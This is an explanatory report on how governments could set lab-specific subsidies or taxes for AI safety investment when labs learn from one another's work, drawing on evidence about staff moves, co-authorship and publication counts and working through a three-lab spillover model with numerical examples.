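# Taxing and subsidising AI safety spending when labs learn from one another

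## What problem does a government face when AI labs learn from one another?

AI labs are companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab's safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power it puts into making its systems less likely to cause harm. Its researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, train them to refuse harmful requests and study how they arrive at their answers.

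AI labs can use much of what other labs learn from safety work. When one lab publishes a way of catching a model that deceives its testers, its rivals can read the paper and copy the method with little effort. Economists call the part of one lab's safety work that another lab can use without paying for it a knowledge spillover. Spillovers let the same work protect more systems, but they also give each lab a reason to wait for others' results. A government that wants more safety work can subsidise safety investment or tax labs that do too little. But rivals learn a lot from some labs and very little from others, so a single rate would pay some labs too much and others too little. The government has to find a rate for each lab, taking into account that changing what one lab does may change what the others do.

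### Safety research as a public good

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others (it is non-rival) and that its supplier cannot stop anyone from using (it is non-excludable). A stable climate is a common example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the idea to AI. A company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so the market may supply too little safety. Each company can also free-ride, relying on the others' safety work while doing less of its own.

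The reasoning predates AI. *Position* (2025), which argues that labs should have to release small open versions of their models, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 point that private actors invest less in inventions than society would prefer because others can copy ideas. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the same logic to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. Whoever builds a hard new benchmark bears the cost, while regulators, business customers and other research groups also use it.

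How public a piece of safety work is depends on what the lab does with it. A published method is close to a pure public good. A method the lab keeps to itself is still non-rival, since a second lab could use it without taking anything away from the first, but the lab can exclude everyone else. Economists call a method shared only among members of a group a club good. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement of this kind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

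A lab that weighs only its own costs and benefits ignores other labs, which could reuse its work, and the public, meaning everyone who would suffer if an AI system did serious harm. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have too little incentive to prevent harm from AI because much of it falls on third parties. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other. A lab whose work nobody could copy would still spend too little on safety because it would ignore the public, and a lab that courts forced to pay in full for the harm it caused would still ignore the value of its research to its rivals.

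Labs do not neglect all safety work, though. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a law article on insuring AI developers, notes that competition pushes labs to try to stop chatbots from inventing facts. These errors annoy customers and keep banks from relying on chatbots, so a lab that fixed the problem would win business. Preventing rare catastrophes brings no such reward. The article also finds it likely that labs undersupply exploratory safety research, which is expensive at the start and easy for others to use afterwards. Part of its evidence is a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, but this does not measure the shortfall in spending.

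*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similarly mixed picture in a formal model of everyday errors, which excludes catastrophes. In the model, one company supplies a language model to competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value that its safety work provides to them. So the case for public money is strongest for work that others can use and for dangers that customers do not notice.

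### How safety knowledge travels

Labs learn from one another most visibly through published research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, appeared in a 2017 paper. Companies have refined it ever since, and it remains central to how they train their systems. Another example is a study, described by Anthropic, in which participants in its Fellows programme and researchers at another company, Thinking Machines Lab, wrote over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on these scenarios and found contradictions in a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Any developer that writes such documents can learn from this finding.

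Labs and outside groups also release tools, such as benchmarks and test software, so others don't have to pay to build their own. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs. California, where much of the industry's workforce lives, does not enforce non-compete clauses, so a safety researcher can leave one lab for a rival and take unpublished know-how with them.

Joint testing is rarer. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests for misaligned behaviour on the other's public models, then released the findings in parallel. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes talks in September 2026 on a legally binding agreement, under which each company would test the other's commercial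 models and keep none of the data. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article on an investment site, the deal got as far as contracts before the companies dropped it.

Felstead adds further possibilities, among them telling each other about safety incidents and near-misses, and pooling computing power for safety work.

These links are unequal, and many run one way. A lab that publishes nothing can still read everything its rivals publish. Links in a supply chain also run one way. In Tsoy's model, the supplier's safety training improves the product of every firm downstream, while a downstream firm's extra training improves only its own product. A single project can be partly open and partly closed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has agreed to analyse OpenAI's models during training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's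 own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish what it discovers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Some labs have reasons that others lack for not sharing safety advances or working together. Blomquist and colleagues note that a safety advance can also make a system more capable, which makes sharing it riskier. Felstead points out that the possibility of an investigation under antitrust law, which bars collusion between competitors, may deter labs from working together even where the law would allow it.

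### The economic terms

An externality is an effect on others that a lab does not take into account when it makes a choice. It can be positive, as when a lab's published test helps a rival find a flaw, or negative, as when a rushed release endangers people who never use the product.

In a Nash equilibrium, no lab can do better by changing only its own choice. For example, two labs might each spend $50 million on safety and have no reason to change that amount alone, even if both would prefer that each spent $80 million. To judge such outcomes, economists imagine a planner, a government that seeks the best total result for labs and the public. The planner would count a rival's gain from a lab's published test as fully as the lab's own gain.

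A corrective subsidy pays a lab, for each unit of safety work, the value of the benefit to others that the lab ignores. If the ignored effect is a harm, a corrective tax charges the lab for it in the same way. Economists call both Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou. If the next dollar of a lab's safety work would save its rivals and the public 60 cents, the subsidy is 60 cents. The government has to measure this benefit at the outcome it is aiming for, because the value of more safety falls as labs become safer.

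The last two terms, strategic substitutes and strategic complements, describe how labs react to each other's safety investments. Investments are strategic substitutes when one lab investing more makes the others want to invest less. For example, a lab might cancel its plan to build a test for dangerous chemistry knowledge because a rival has released a good one. Investments are strategic complements when one lab investing more makes the others want to invest more too, as when a rival publishes a tool for inspecting a model's inner workings and a lab hires people to build on it.

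Helpful spillovers need not go with complements, nor harmful ones with substitutes. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2019) gives examples of several combinations. When people gather information that their neighbours can also use, the neighbours benefit and gather less themselves, so a positive externality goes with substitutes. When each person's investment makes the neighbours' investments more productive, a positive externality goes with complements. That interaction can also have the opposite sign, as when firms invest before competing in the same market. Each firm's investment then harms its rivals and discourages them from investing, so a negative externality goes with substitutes.

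*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the remaining combination in AI competition. In the model, a lab that speeds up its research adds to a danger that all labs share, and when one lab slows down, the others slow part of the way too. Gan warns that this reaction depends on how the prize for winning is set up. A planner can use the sign of the externality to decide whether to encourage or discourage an activity, but whether the other labs add to the policy's effect or undo some of it depends on the sign of their reaction.

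### The model and the three-lab example

A small model makes these ideas exact. Lab i chooses an amount of safety investment, x_i. It can also use a share g_ij of the work of each other lab j. Its usable safety is its own work plus whatever reaches it:

X_i = x_i + Σ_j g_ij x_j

where the sum runs over the other labs. The lab's systems need an amount T of safety, and the shortfall is what is missing:

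d_i = T − X_i

Lab i's loss has two parts, the damage it suffers from the shortfall and the cost of its own work:

L_i = ½ d_i² + ½ x_i²

The squares mean that each further unit of shortfall adds more loss than the last, and each further unit of work costs more. The public bears h times the lab's own shortfall loss, or h × ½ d_i². If h = 4, a shortfall that causes a loss of 10 for the lab causes a loss of 40 for the public. Each lab minimises only its own loss, L_i, while the planner minimises the total loss of all the labs and the public.

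One more small unit of work by lab i lowers its shortfall loss at the rate d_i and raises its costs at the rate x_i, so the lab stops where the two are equal. Work that reaches it from other labs reduces d_i without raising its costs, so it stops sooner. Safety investments in this model are therefore strategic substitutes with a positive externality, as in the information-gathering example of Galeotti and colleagues, which the model closely follows. The model also includes harm to the public, which their example does not.

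The running example has three labs, A, B and C, with T = 10. B and C can each use half of A's work, and nothing else flows. The spillover matrix G sets this out:

| | A's work | B's work | C's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that A can use | – | 0 | 0 |
| Share that B can use | 0.5 | – | 0 |
| Share that C can use | 0.5 | 0 | – |

Reading down A's column gives the spillovers A sends, and reading along B's row gives the spillovers B receives. Suppose, just to try out the arithmetic, that B and C each spend 3, and compare two choices for A:

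| | A spends 4 | A spends 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's loss | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| B's loss | 17 | 12.5 | −4.5 |
| C's loss | 17 | 12.5 | −4.5 |
| Public's loss | 43h | 24h | −19h |

A has no reason to prefer 6 to 4, since the extra cost exactly cancels the benefit of its smaller shortfall. Everybody else is better off with 6. The labs would settle on different amounts, which take a little more algebra to find, but a subsidy has to close this same gap between A's interest and everyone's combined interest.

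The model treats safety as a single quantity, although a better test for cyberattack skills does nothing to fix a chatbot that encourages delusions. It also gives every lab the same need T and leaves out the race to build more capable systems.

Two bodies of research each cover part of the problem. Network economists can handle links of different strengths, but often under convenient assumptions. The main results of Galeotti and colleagues assume that links are equally strong in both directions, which is not true in the three-lab example. Golub (2026) concedes in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* that this symmetry is unlikely in most applications. Models of AI races include the pressure to move fast but tend to simplify safety; Gan's, for example, holds safety effort fixed. The closest relative may be *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026), in which a platform that can perfectly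 measure each developer's spillover sets a subsidy to match it. But those developers build on an AI company's platform and invest in capability. No published study appears to have worked out such subsidies for safety investment using data on real labs.

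## How closely are AI labs linked, and what has been measured?

In the three-lab example, B and C can each use half of A's safety work. That figure is invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real share for actual labs. Researchers have measured possible proxies for it: how many people move between companies, who writes papers together, how much safety research each lab publishes and how quickly rivals catch up.

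### Staff moves across the economy

The broadest evidence on staff moves comes from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They used about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, supplied by the data company Revelio Labs, and identified AI jobs by searching job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms. They measured the link from one company to another by counting the moves from AI jobs at the first company to jobs at the second. They built a separate network for each market and year, covering the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022.

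AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The top tenth of hiring companies took in 55.8% of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73% in 2022. For all other workers, the top tenth's share stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring in 2022, but by a much smaller margin. Past hiring also helped a company more in AI than elsewhere. An American company that had hired twice as many AI workers as a competitor could expect to hire about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with about 1.95 times for other workers.

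The top-ranked companies changed more often for AI workers than for other workers. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, which gives a high score to companies that attract workers from other high-scoring companies. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the companies in the top tenth for AI workers were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for other workers. A government that estimated G from staff moves would have to redo the estimate often.

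Companies with better positions in the network tended to be worth more. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value (roughly its shares and debt, less its cash) was about 2.3% higher the next year, after allowing for its workforce and assets. Companies whose rank jumped were later worth about 10% more than similar companies whose rank did not. The evidence on earnings was weaker. New hires may have brought useful knowledge, but Li and colleagues point out that a company with improving prospects would attract both workers and investors anyway.

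The study has larger gaps when used as a guide to G. It covers only publicly listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and it counts Google DeepMind as part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It ignores moves between the three markets. It also counts robotics and hardware jobs as AI jobs and has no category for safety.

PageRank is also the wrong score for setting a subsidy, because it is high for companies that receive workers, whereas a corrective subsidy depends on what a lab's work does for others. A researcher who leaves lab j for lab i takes knowledge of j's work to i, so the move is evidence about g_ij, in j's column. To estimate the spillovers from a lab, a government should look at who leaves it and where they go.

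### Staff moves among the leading labs

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures for the leading labs themselves, from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

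An earlier analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, also found that staff moved mostly towards Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Growth explains part of this imbalance. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year since 2022, against 27% at DeepMind, and a lab that more than doubles every year has to hire many more people than it loses.

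Many new hires come from outside AI labs. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, found that Google was the largest source of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by Meta. But its lists also include the payments company Stripe and the data company Databricks, whose engineers are unlikely to know much about a rival lab's safety research.

Even people who move between labs may not bring any safety knowledge with them. Zeki does not count safety staff separately, and only 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind specialised in language models or in systems that combine text with images and sound. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, moved from Google to Anthropic in June 2026 and counts as much in these figures as a safety researcher would.

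Safety specialists can also move to other kinds of work. Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI and left to help found Thinking Machines Lab. She then returned to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help build their successors, according to a report in The Information cited by Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

### Papers written together

Co-authorship can at least be limited to safety research. For *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students collected 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and linked everyone who had written a paper together. On a paper with n authors, each pair gets a link of weight

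1 / √(n − 1)

which is 1 for two authors, 0.5 for five and 0.1 for 101. The formula stops papers with very long author lists from swamping the map, but only partly. Each author of the 101-author paper still collects links worth 10 in total, against 1 for each author of a two-author paper.

For institutions, the students used a different formula. If a paper has a authors from one institution and b from another, the link between the two is

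ln(1 + a × b)

A ten-author paper split evenly between two labs gives a link strength of about 3.3, while a nine-to-one split gives 2.3. The assumption is that a collaboration is stronger when more people know each other across the two labs.

Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected group, which a few people keep connected. Fewer than 10% of authors listed different institutions on different papers, but they make up more than 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had changed employer in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each produced more of the papers than any institution outside the three, but their researchers mostly write with colleagues at their own lab, and the labs ranked well below elite universities on a measure of how well connected an institution's partners are.

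That result depends on which papers the students chose. They picked them by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking their list against four expert reading lists, to capture what people in the field regard as essential. Commenters thought 200 was too few. One noted that MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers alone. A newcomer on such a programme may list a university on the paper even though the mentor works at a lab, and the students accepted that this could make universities look more central than they are. Another commenter suggested following citations, since about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the papers in the collection.

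A much larger collection of papers also suggests that labs do little research with outsiders. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and reports surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities.

A missing link on a co-authorship map is weak evidence about G, though, because a lab can use a rival's paper without having helped to write it. Joint papers are better evidence of how unpublished know-how spreads, because people who work together share much that they never publish. Co-authorship links are also symmetric, so the link from OpenAI to a university is as strong as the link back, whereas g_ij and g_ji can be very different.

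### What labs publish

Published papers probably reach the most rivals, because anyone can read them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit grades nine AI companies, counts each company's technical papers on preventing large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
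| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three companies account for about 90% of the total, but the numbers depend heavily on how safety research is defined. Strauss and colleagues, who also count research on bias, privacy and reliability, found 383 safety papers with authors from the five companies they studied between January 2020 and March 2025.

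Citations come closer to measuring use, but the data are incomplete. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their dataset lacked an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise their total for all of OpenAI's work on generative AI, which is 17,709, by almost three quarters.

The same paper shows why safety spillovers are hard to separate from capability spillovers. A rival that copied the method got a model that was less likely to produce harmful answers and better at doing what customers asked, and none of these measures separates the two benefits. A government that subsidised the work for its safety value would also be paying for faster capability progress.

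Labs may also be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month delay for some sensitive papers, and that researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in its products. Rivals could often use such work to find the same weaknesses in their own products. DeepMind's safety papers on extreme risks fell from 13 in 2023 to nine in 2025, although it published seven in the first five months of 2026. Anthropic's rose from seven in 2023 to 20 in 2025.

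To turn a count of papers into a share of each lab's safety work, a government would also need to know how much safety work the lab does in total, which labs don't disclose. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Five companies answered its survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese lab, gave a number. It reported more than ten technical staff, in a team that works on the safety of current products.

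Outsiders have tried to count the labs' safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, puts the count at about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. According to the summary, the count has no clear definition of safety work. The count also leaves out computing power, which can be a large part of what an experiment costs.

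### How fast rivals catch up

In capability, rivals come close to matching each new result within weeks, which suggests that spillovers are large. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test scores into one index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

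But a lab can catch up without learning from its rivals, by finding the same idea independently or training a model with more computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to growth in computing power. It also finds that some efficiency gains stay with the developer that made them, so technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. The seven-week figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long knowledge takes to leak.

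No similar figures seem to exist for safety. Researchers could collect some by recording when a lab publishes a safety method and when each rival first reports using it in its model documentation, although this would miss any rival that adopted the method without reporting it.

### Returns to research in other industries

Economists have better estimates for company research in general. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen studied American companies from 1981 to 2001. One company's research can help others that work on similar technology, but it can also take sales from companies that sell similar products. To separate these effects, the economists measured how close each pair of companies was in technology, using their patents, and in the products they sold. They also used changes in tax credits, which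 made research cheaper for some companies than for others, to isolate the effect of the research itself.

Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013) that research earned a return of about 21% for the company that paid for it and about 55% for society as a whole. Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen used data up to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019) and found returns of about 14% and 58%, so society's return was about four times the company's.

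These figures make large spillovers between AI labs plausible, but they are averages over many industries and can't give the value of any single entry of G. Technological closeness is also the same in both directions, so the method would give A and B equal access to each other's work. Much safety research never leads to a patent. The social return counts companies' gains in output, so it leaves out most of the harm that safety work prevents, which the model captures with h.

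### Which entries could be estimated now

A simple way to organise the evidence is to divide each entry of G into two parts:

g_ij = p_j × a_i + m_ij

Here p_j is the share of lab j's safety work that it publishes, a_i is the share of published work that lab i can use, and m_ij is what reaches lab i in other ways, mainly through people who change jobs. Suppose a lab publishes 60% of its safety work, a rival can use half of what is published, and former employees bring another 5%. The entry is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.35.

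The easiest links to estimate are those close to zero. The Future of Life Institute's count includes no papers from xAI, which also seems to have almost no safety staff, so other labs probably gain very little from its safety work. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no papers in the count either, but they release models that anyone can download, and rivals might learn something from how those models behave.

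For Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, p_j is clearly above zero, but any exact value would be a guess until the labs disclose how much safety work they do. The staff figures suggest that when people change jobs, Anthropic gains more safety knowledge from OpenAI and DeepMind than it gives back. How much more is unknown, because nobody has measured how much one researcher brings.

Researchers know least about a_i. A lab with a large safety team and similar models can presumably use more of what it reads than a lab with neither, but no study has tested this. Estimates of the links between American and Chinese labs are also mostly guesswork. Both sides can read the same papers, but the large study of staff moves does not cover China, and the figures from Zeki and SignalFire do not measure moves between the two countries.

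## Which subsidy or tax would correct each lab's choice?

If a government knew every entry of G, it could set a rate for each lab by comparing how much safety work the lab would choose with how much a planner would choose for it.

### Deriving the subsidy

Without any policy, lab i stops where its next unit of work costs as much as it saves, x_i = d_i. If the government pays the lab s_i for each unit, the next unit is worth d_i + s_i, and the lab stops where

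x_i = d_i + s_i

The planner counts more benefits from the same unit of work. A smaller shortfall at lab i saves the lab d_i and the public h × d_i, which comes to (1 + h) d_i. Other labs benefit too. Lab k can use a share g_ki of the unit, so its own shortfall falls by g_ki, which saves lab k and the public (1 + h) g_ki d_k. Adding up these savings over all the other labs, the planner would have lab i stop where

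x_i = (1 + h)(d_i + Σ_k g_ki d_k)

The lab makes the planner's choice when the right-hand sides of the two conditions are equal. Subtracting d_i from the planner's side leaves the corrective subsidy:

s_i = h d_i + (1 + h) Σ_k g_ki d_k

The formula uses the shortfalls at the planner's outcome, when every lab faces its own correct rate. It stays the same if some labs need more safety than others or can produce it more cheaply, because those differences change only the sizes of the shortfalls. If some labs' systems could do more public harm than others', each lab needs its own h, and the subsidy becomes h_i d_i + Σ_k (1 + h_k) g_ki d_k. A's rate then depends partly on how dangerous B's and C's systems are.

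### What the subsidy pays for

The term h d_i is a payment to lab i for protecting the public from the lab's own systems. Every lab with a shortfall receives it, including a lab like xAI that seems to publish no safety research. The payment per unit of work is highest for the lab with the largest shortfall, because the next unit prevents the most harm there.

Paying the least safe lab the highest rate may look unfair, but a government can get the same result with a charge. If each lab had to pay for the harm its shortfall does to the public, h × ½ d_i², it would choose x_i = (1 + h) d_i without a subsidy for reducing that harm. The government would then only have to subsidise spillovers, at a rate of (1 + h) Σ_k g_ki d_k.

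The spillover payment depends on column i of G, which lists how much of lab i's work each other lab can use. It weights each link by the recipient's shortfall. Suppose h = 0 and a rival can use half of a lab's work. The lab earns 2 per unit for that link if the rival's shortfall is 4, but only 0.5 if the shortfall is 1. A government that paid labs by the number of rivals reading their papers would pay the same in both cases.

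The formula does not include row i, which lists what lab i receives, so a lab earns no subsidy for learning from others. But what a lab receives does affect the subsidies other labs should get for helping it. Suppose that in the three-lab example C could also use half of B's work. With h = 0, A's correct subsidy falls from 3.33 to 2.62 even though its links are unchanged, because B now does more work and C gets help from two labs. B's subsidy rises from zero to 1.21.

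### The three-lab example, solved

Without policy, A receives nothing towards the 10 units it needs, so it sets x_A = 10 − x_A and does 5 units. B can use half of that, so it sets x_B = 10 − 2.5 − x_B and does 3.75, as does C.

Now set h = 0, so that the planner cares only about the three labs. Since neither B nor C helps anyone else, their subsidies are zero. A's subsidy is half of B's shortfall plus half of C's. Solving the planner's conditions together gives the last column of this table, which also shows the best that a government could do with one rate for everybody:

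| With h = 0 | No policy | Same subsidy for all (1.2) | Corrective subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for A | 0 | 1.2 | 3.33 |
| Subsidy for B and C (each) | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| A's work | 5 | 5.6 | 6.67 |
| B's and C's work (each) | 3.75 | 4.2 | 3.33 |
| A's shortfall | 5 | 4.4 | 3.33 |
| B's and C's shortfall (each) | 3.75 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Total loss | 53.1 | 52 | 50 |

The single rate achieves only 36% of the possible gain. It pays A too little, and it pays B and C to do more work than they would without policy. B and C should do slightly less, because A's extra work replaces some of theirs (crowding out). The three shortfalls in the last column are equal only because of the numbers in this example.

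The public's stake changes the picture. With h = 1, a shortfall costs the public as much as it costs the lab. The planner wants 8 units from A and 4 each from B and C, leaving every lab with a shortfall of 2. A's subsidy is then

s_A = 1 × 2 + 2 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) = 6

and B and C each get 2, all of it for protecting the public from their own systems. Total loss, including the public's, falls from 79.7 to 60.

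A single rate also does much better when the public has more at stake:

| Public harm (h) | Subsidy for A | Subsidy for B and C (each) | Best single rate | Share of the possible gain from the single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 1.2 | 36% |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 80% |
| 4 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 90% |

When h is large, much of the subsidy pays for preventing public harm, which all three labs can cause. So a government worried mainly about catastrophes could achieve most of the gain in this example without knowing G. This would be less true if the labs' systems differed greatly in how dangerous they were. Knowing who learns from whom is most valuable when safety research mainly helps other labs avoid their own losses.

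### Using the right shortfalls

A government can observe, at best, labs' current shortfalls. If it puts these larger shortfalls into the formula, it will pay too much.

With h = 0, the mistake is small. A's subsidy is 3.75 instead of 3.33, and total loss is 50.05 instead of 50. With h = 1, the mistake is serious. Subsidies calculated from today's shortfalls of 5, 3.75 and 3.75 would be 12.5 for A and 3.75 for each of the others. A would do 11.25 units of work, more than the 10 that its systems need, and total loss would be 81.5, which is worse than the 79.7 with no policy.

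The government could avoid this by predicting how labs will respond, which requires a good estimate of their costs. It could also raise each rate towards the formula's value in small steps, recalculating that value after the labs have adjusted to each step. In the three-lab example, the rates settle at their correct values.

### Who pays

The payments can be much larger than the gain. With h = 0, the government pays A 3.33 for each of 6.67 units, or 22.2 in all, to lower total loss by 3.1. The planner in this model doesn't count the payments as a loss because they only transfer money from taxpayers to A. But real governments have limited budgets, and taxes have their own costs.

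The government only has to pay the full subsidy on the last unit of work, though. If it paid A only for work beyond the 5 units A would do anyway, A would have the same incentive and the bill would fall to 5.6. A would still accept, because the extra work raises its own loss by only 2.8.

A fixed levy of 2.78 on each of B and C would cover this bill and leave both slightly better off, because each gains 2.95 from A's extra work. The levy has to be fixed because a charge that rose with B's or C's own safety work would discourage that work. Tsoy similarly suggests that a regulator could subsidise safety work at a company that supplies a model to many others, and recover part of the money through taxes on the companies in the market.

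Tsoy's supplier also differs from lab A in that it sells access to its model and can charge more when the model is safer. It therefore already collects part of what its safety work is worth to its customers, and a subsidy should cover only the rest. If B and C together already paid A a price of 1 for each unit of its work, A's correct subsidy would fall from 3.33 to 2.33.

A per-unit subsidy may also fail to get exploratory research started, because a lab might find each further experiment worthwhile at the subsidised price and still not think the whole project worth its initial cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that public grants remain essential for such research. It also suggests that compulsory insurance could help if the insurer were a mutual, a company owned by its customers. AI developers would then have to pay into what is in effect a joint venture on safety research,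 and all of them could use the results.

### Paying labs to share

So far G has been fixed, and the government has only changed how much work A does. It might instead persuade A to share more of the work it already does.

In the three-lab example, with h = 0 and no subsidy, raising the share that B and C can use from 0.5 to 0.59 would lower total loss to 50, the same as under the best possible subsidy. At a share of 0.6, total loss would be 49.5. Sharing is this effective because it costs A nothing in the model, whereas each extra unit of work costs more than the last.

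Real labs have reasons to hold work back, and a government would have to compensate them. *Network Interventions* (2026) models people who decide both how much to do and how strongly to link to others. A small subsidy for links can improve total welfare much more than a small subsidy for the activity. But if people have no reason to avoid links, paying for the activity is the cheaper way to produce the same spillovers, because more activity makes links more useful and they grow without a separate payment. If people would rather avoid links, paying for them can be part of the best policy.

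The right subsidy or tax for AI labs probably depends on the kind of research. Publishing a new benchmark can bring a lab recognition and recruits, so a government might only need to subsidise the research, not its publication. A lab has more to lose from publishing a study that reveals weaknesses in its own product, so subsidising that research might only produce more internal reports.

### When the correct policy is a tax

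Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, as OpenAI's method for training models on human feedback did. If faster capability progress is dangerous, part of what rivals learn from lab A does harm.

Other safety work could enable misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for making a model do what its operator wants could raise the risk of a catastrophe if the operator has bad intentions. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also warns that people could deliberately misuse alignment methods, but it opposes halting the research, partly because poorly aligned models have already hurt people and would do more damage as they gained autonomy. In the model's terms, the research has both benefits and harms, and whether to subsidise or tax it depends on which are larger.

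Let each unit of A's work do harm k to others, whether through capability or misuse. The planner subtracts k from the value of A's next unit, and A's corrective subsidy becomes

s_A = h d_A + (1 + h)(0.5 d_B + 0.5 d_C) − k

The shortfalls also depend on k, so the rate does not simply fall by k. As A does less work, all three labs become less safe, and a unit of A's safety work becomes more valuable. Solving the conditions again with h = 1 gives

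s_A = 6 − 0.6k

| Harm per unit of A's work (k) | Policy for A | A's work | Subsidy for B and C (each) | B's and C's work (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | subsidy of 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | subsidy of 3 | 6.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 10 | none | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 15 | tax of 3 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 5.5 |

Above k = 10, the government should tax A's safety work. It should still subsidise B and C, and their subsidies rise because they get less help from A. With h = 0, the tax starts at k = 3.75 because there is no public benefit to offset the harm.

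A government that ignored the leak would pay subsidies of 6, 2 and 2, which would be correct if there were no leak. With the leak, these subsidies would make total loss higher than having no policy whenever k was above about 6.6. At k = 10, total loss would be 140 with those subsidies, 129.7 with no policy and 125 with the correct ones.

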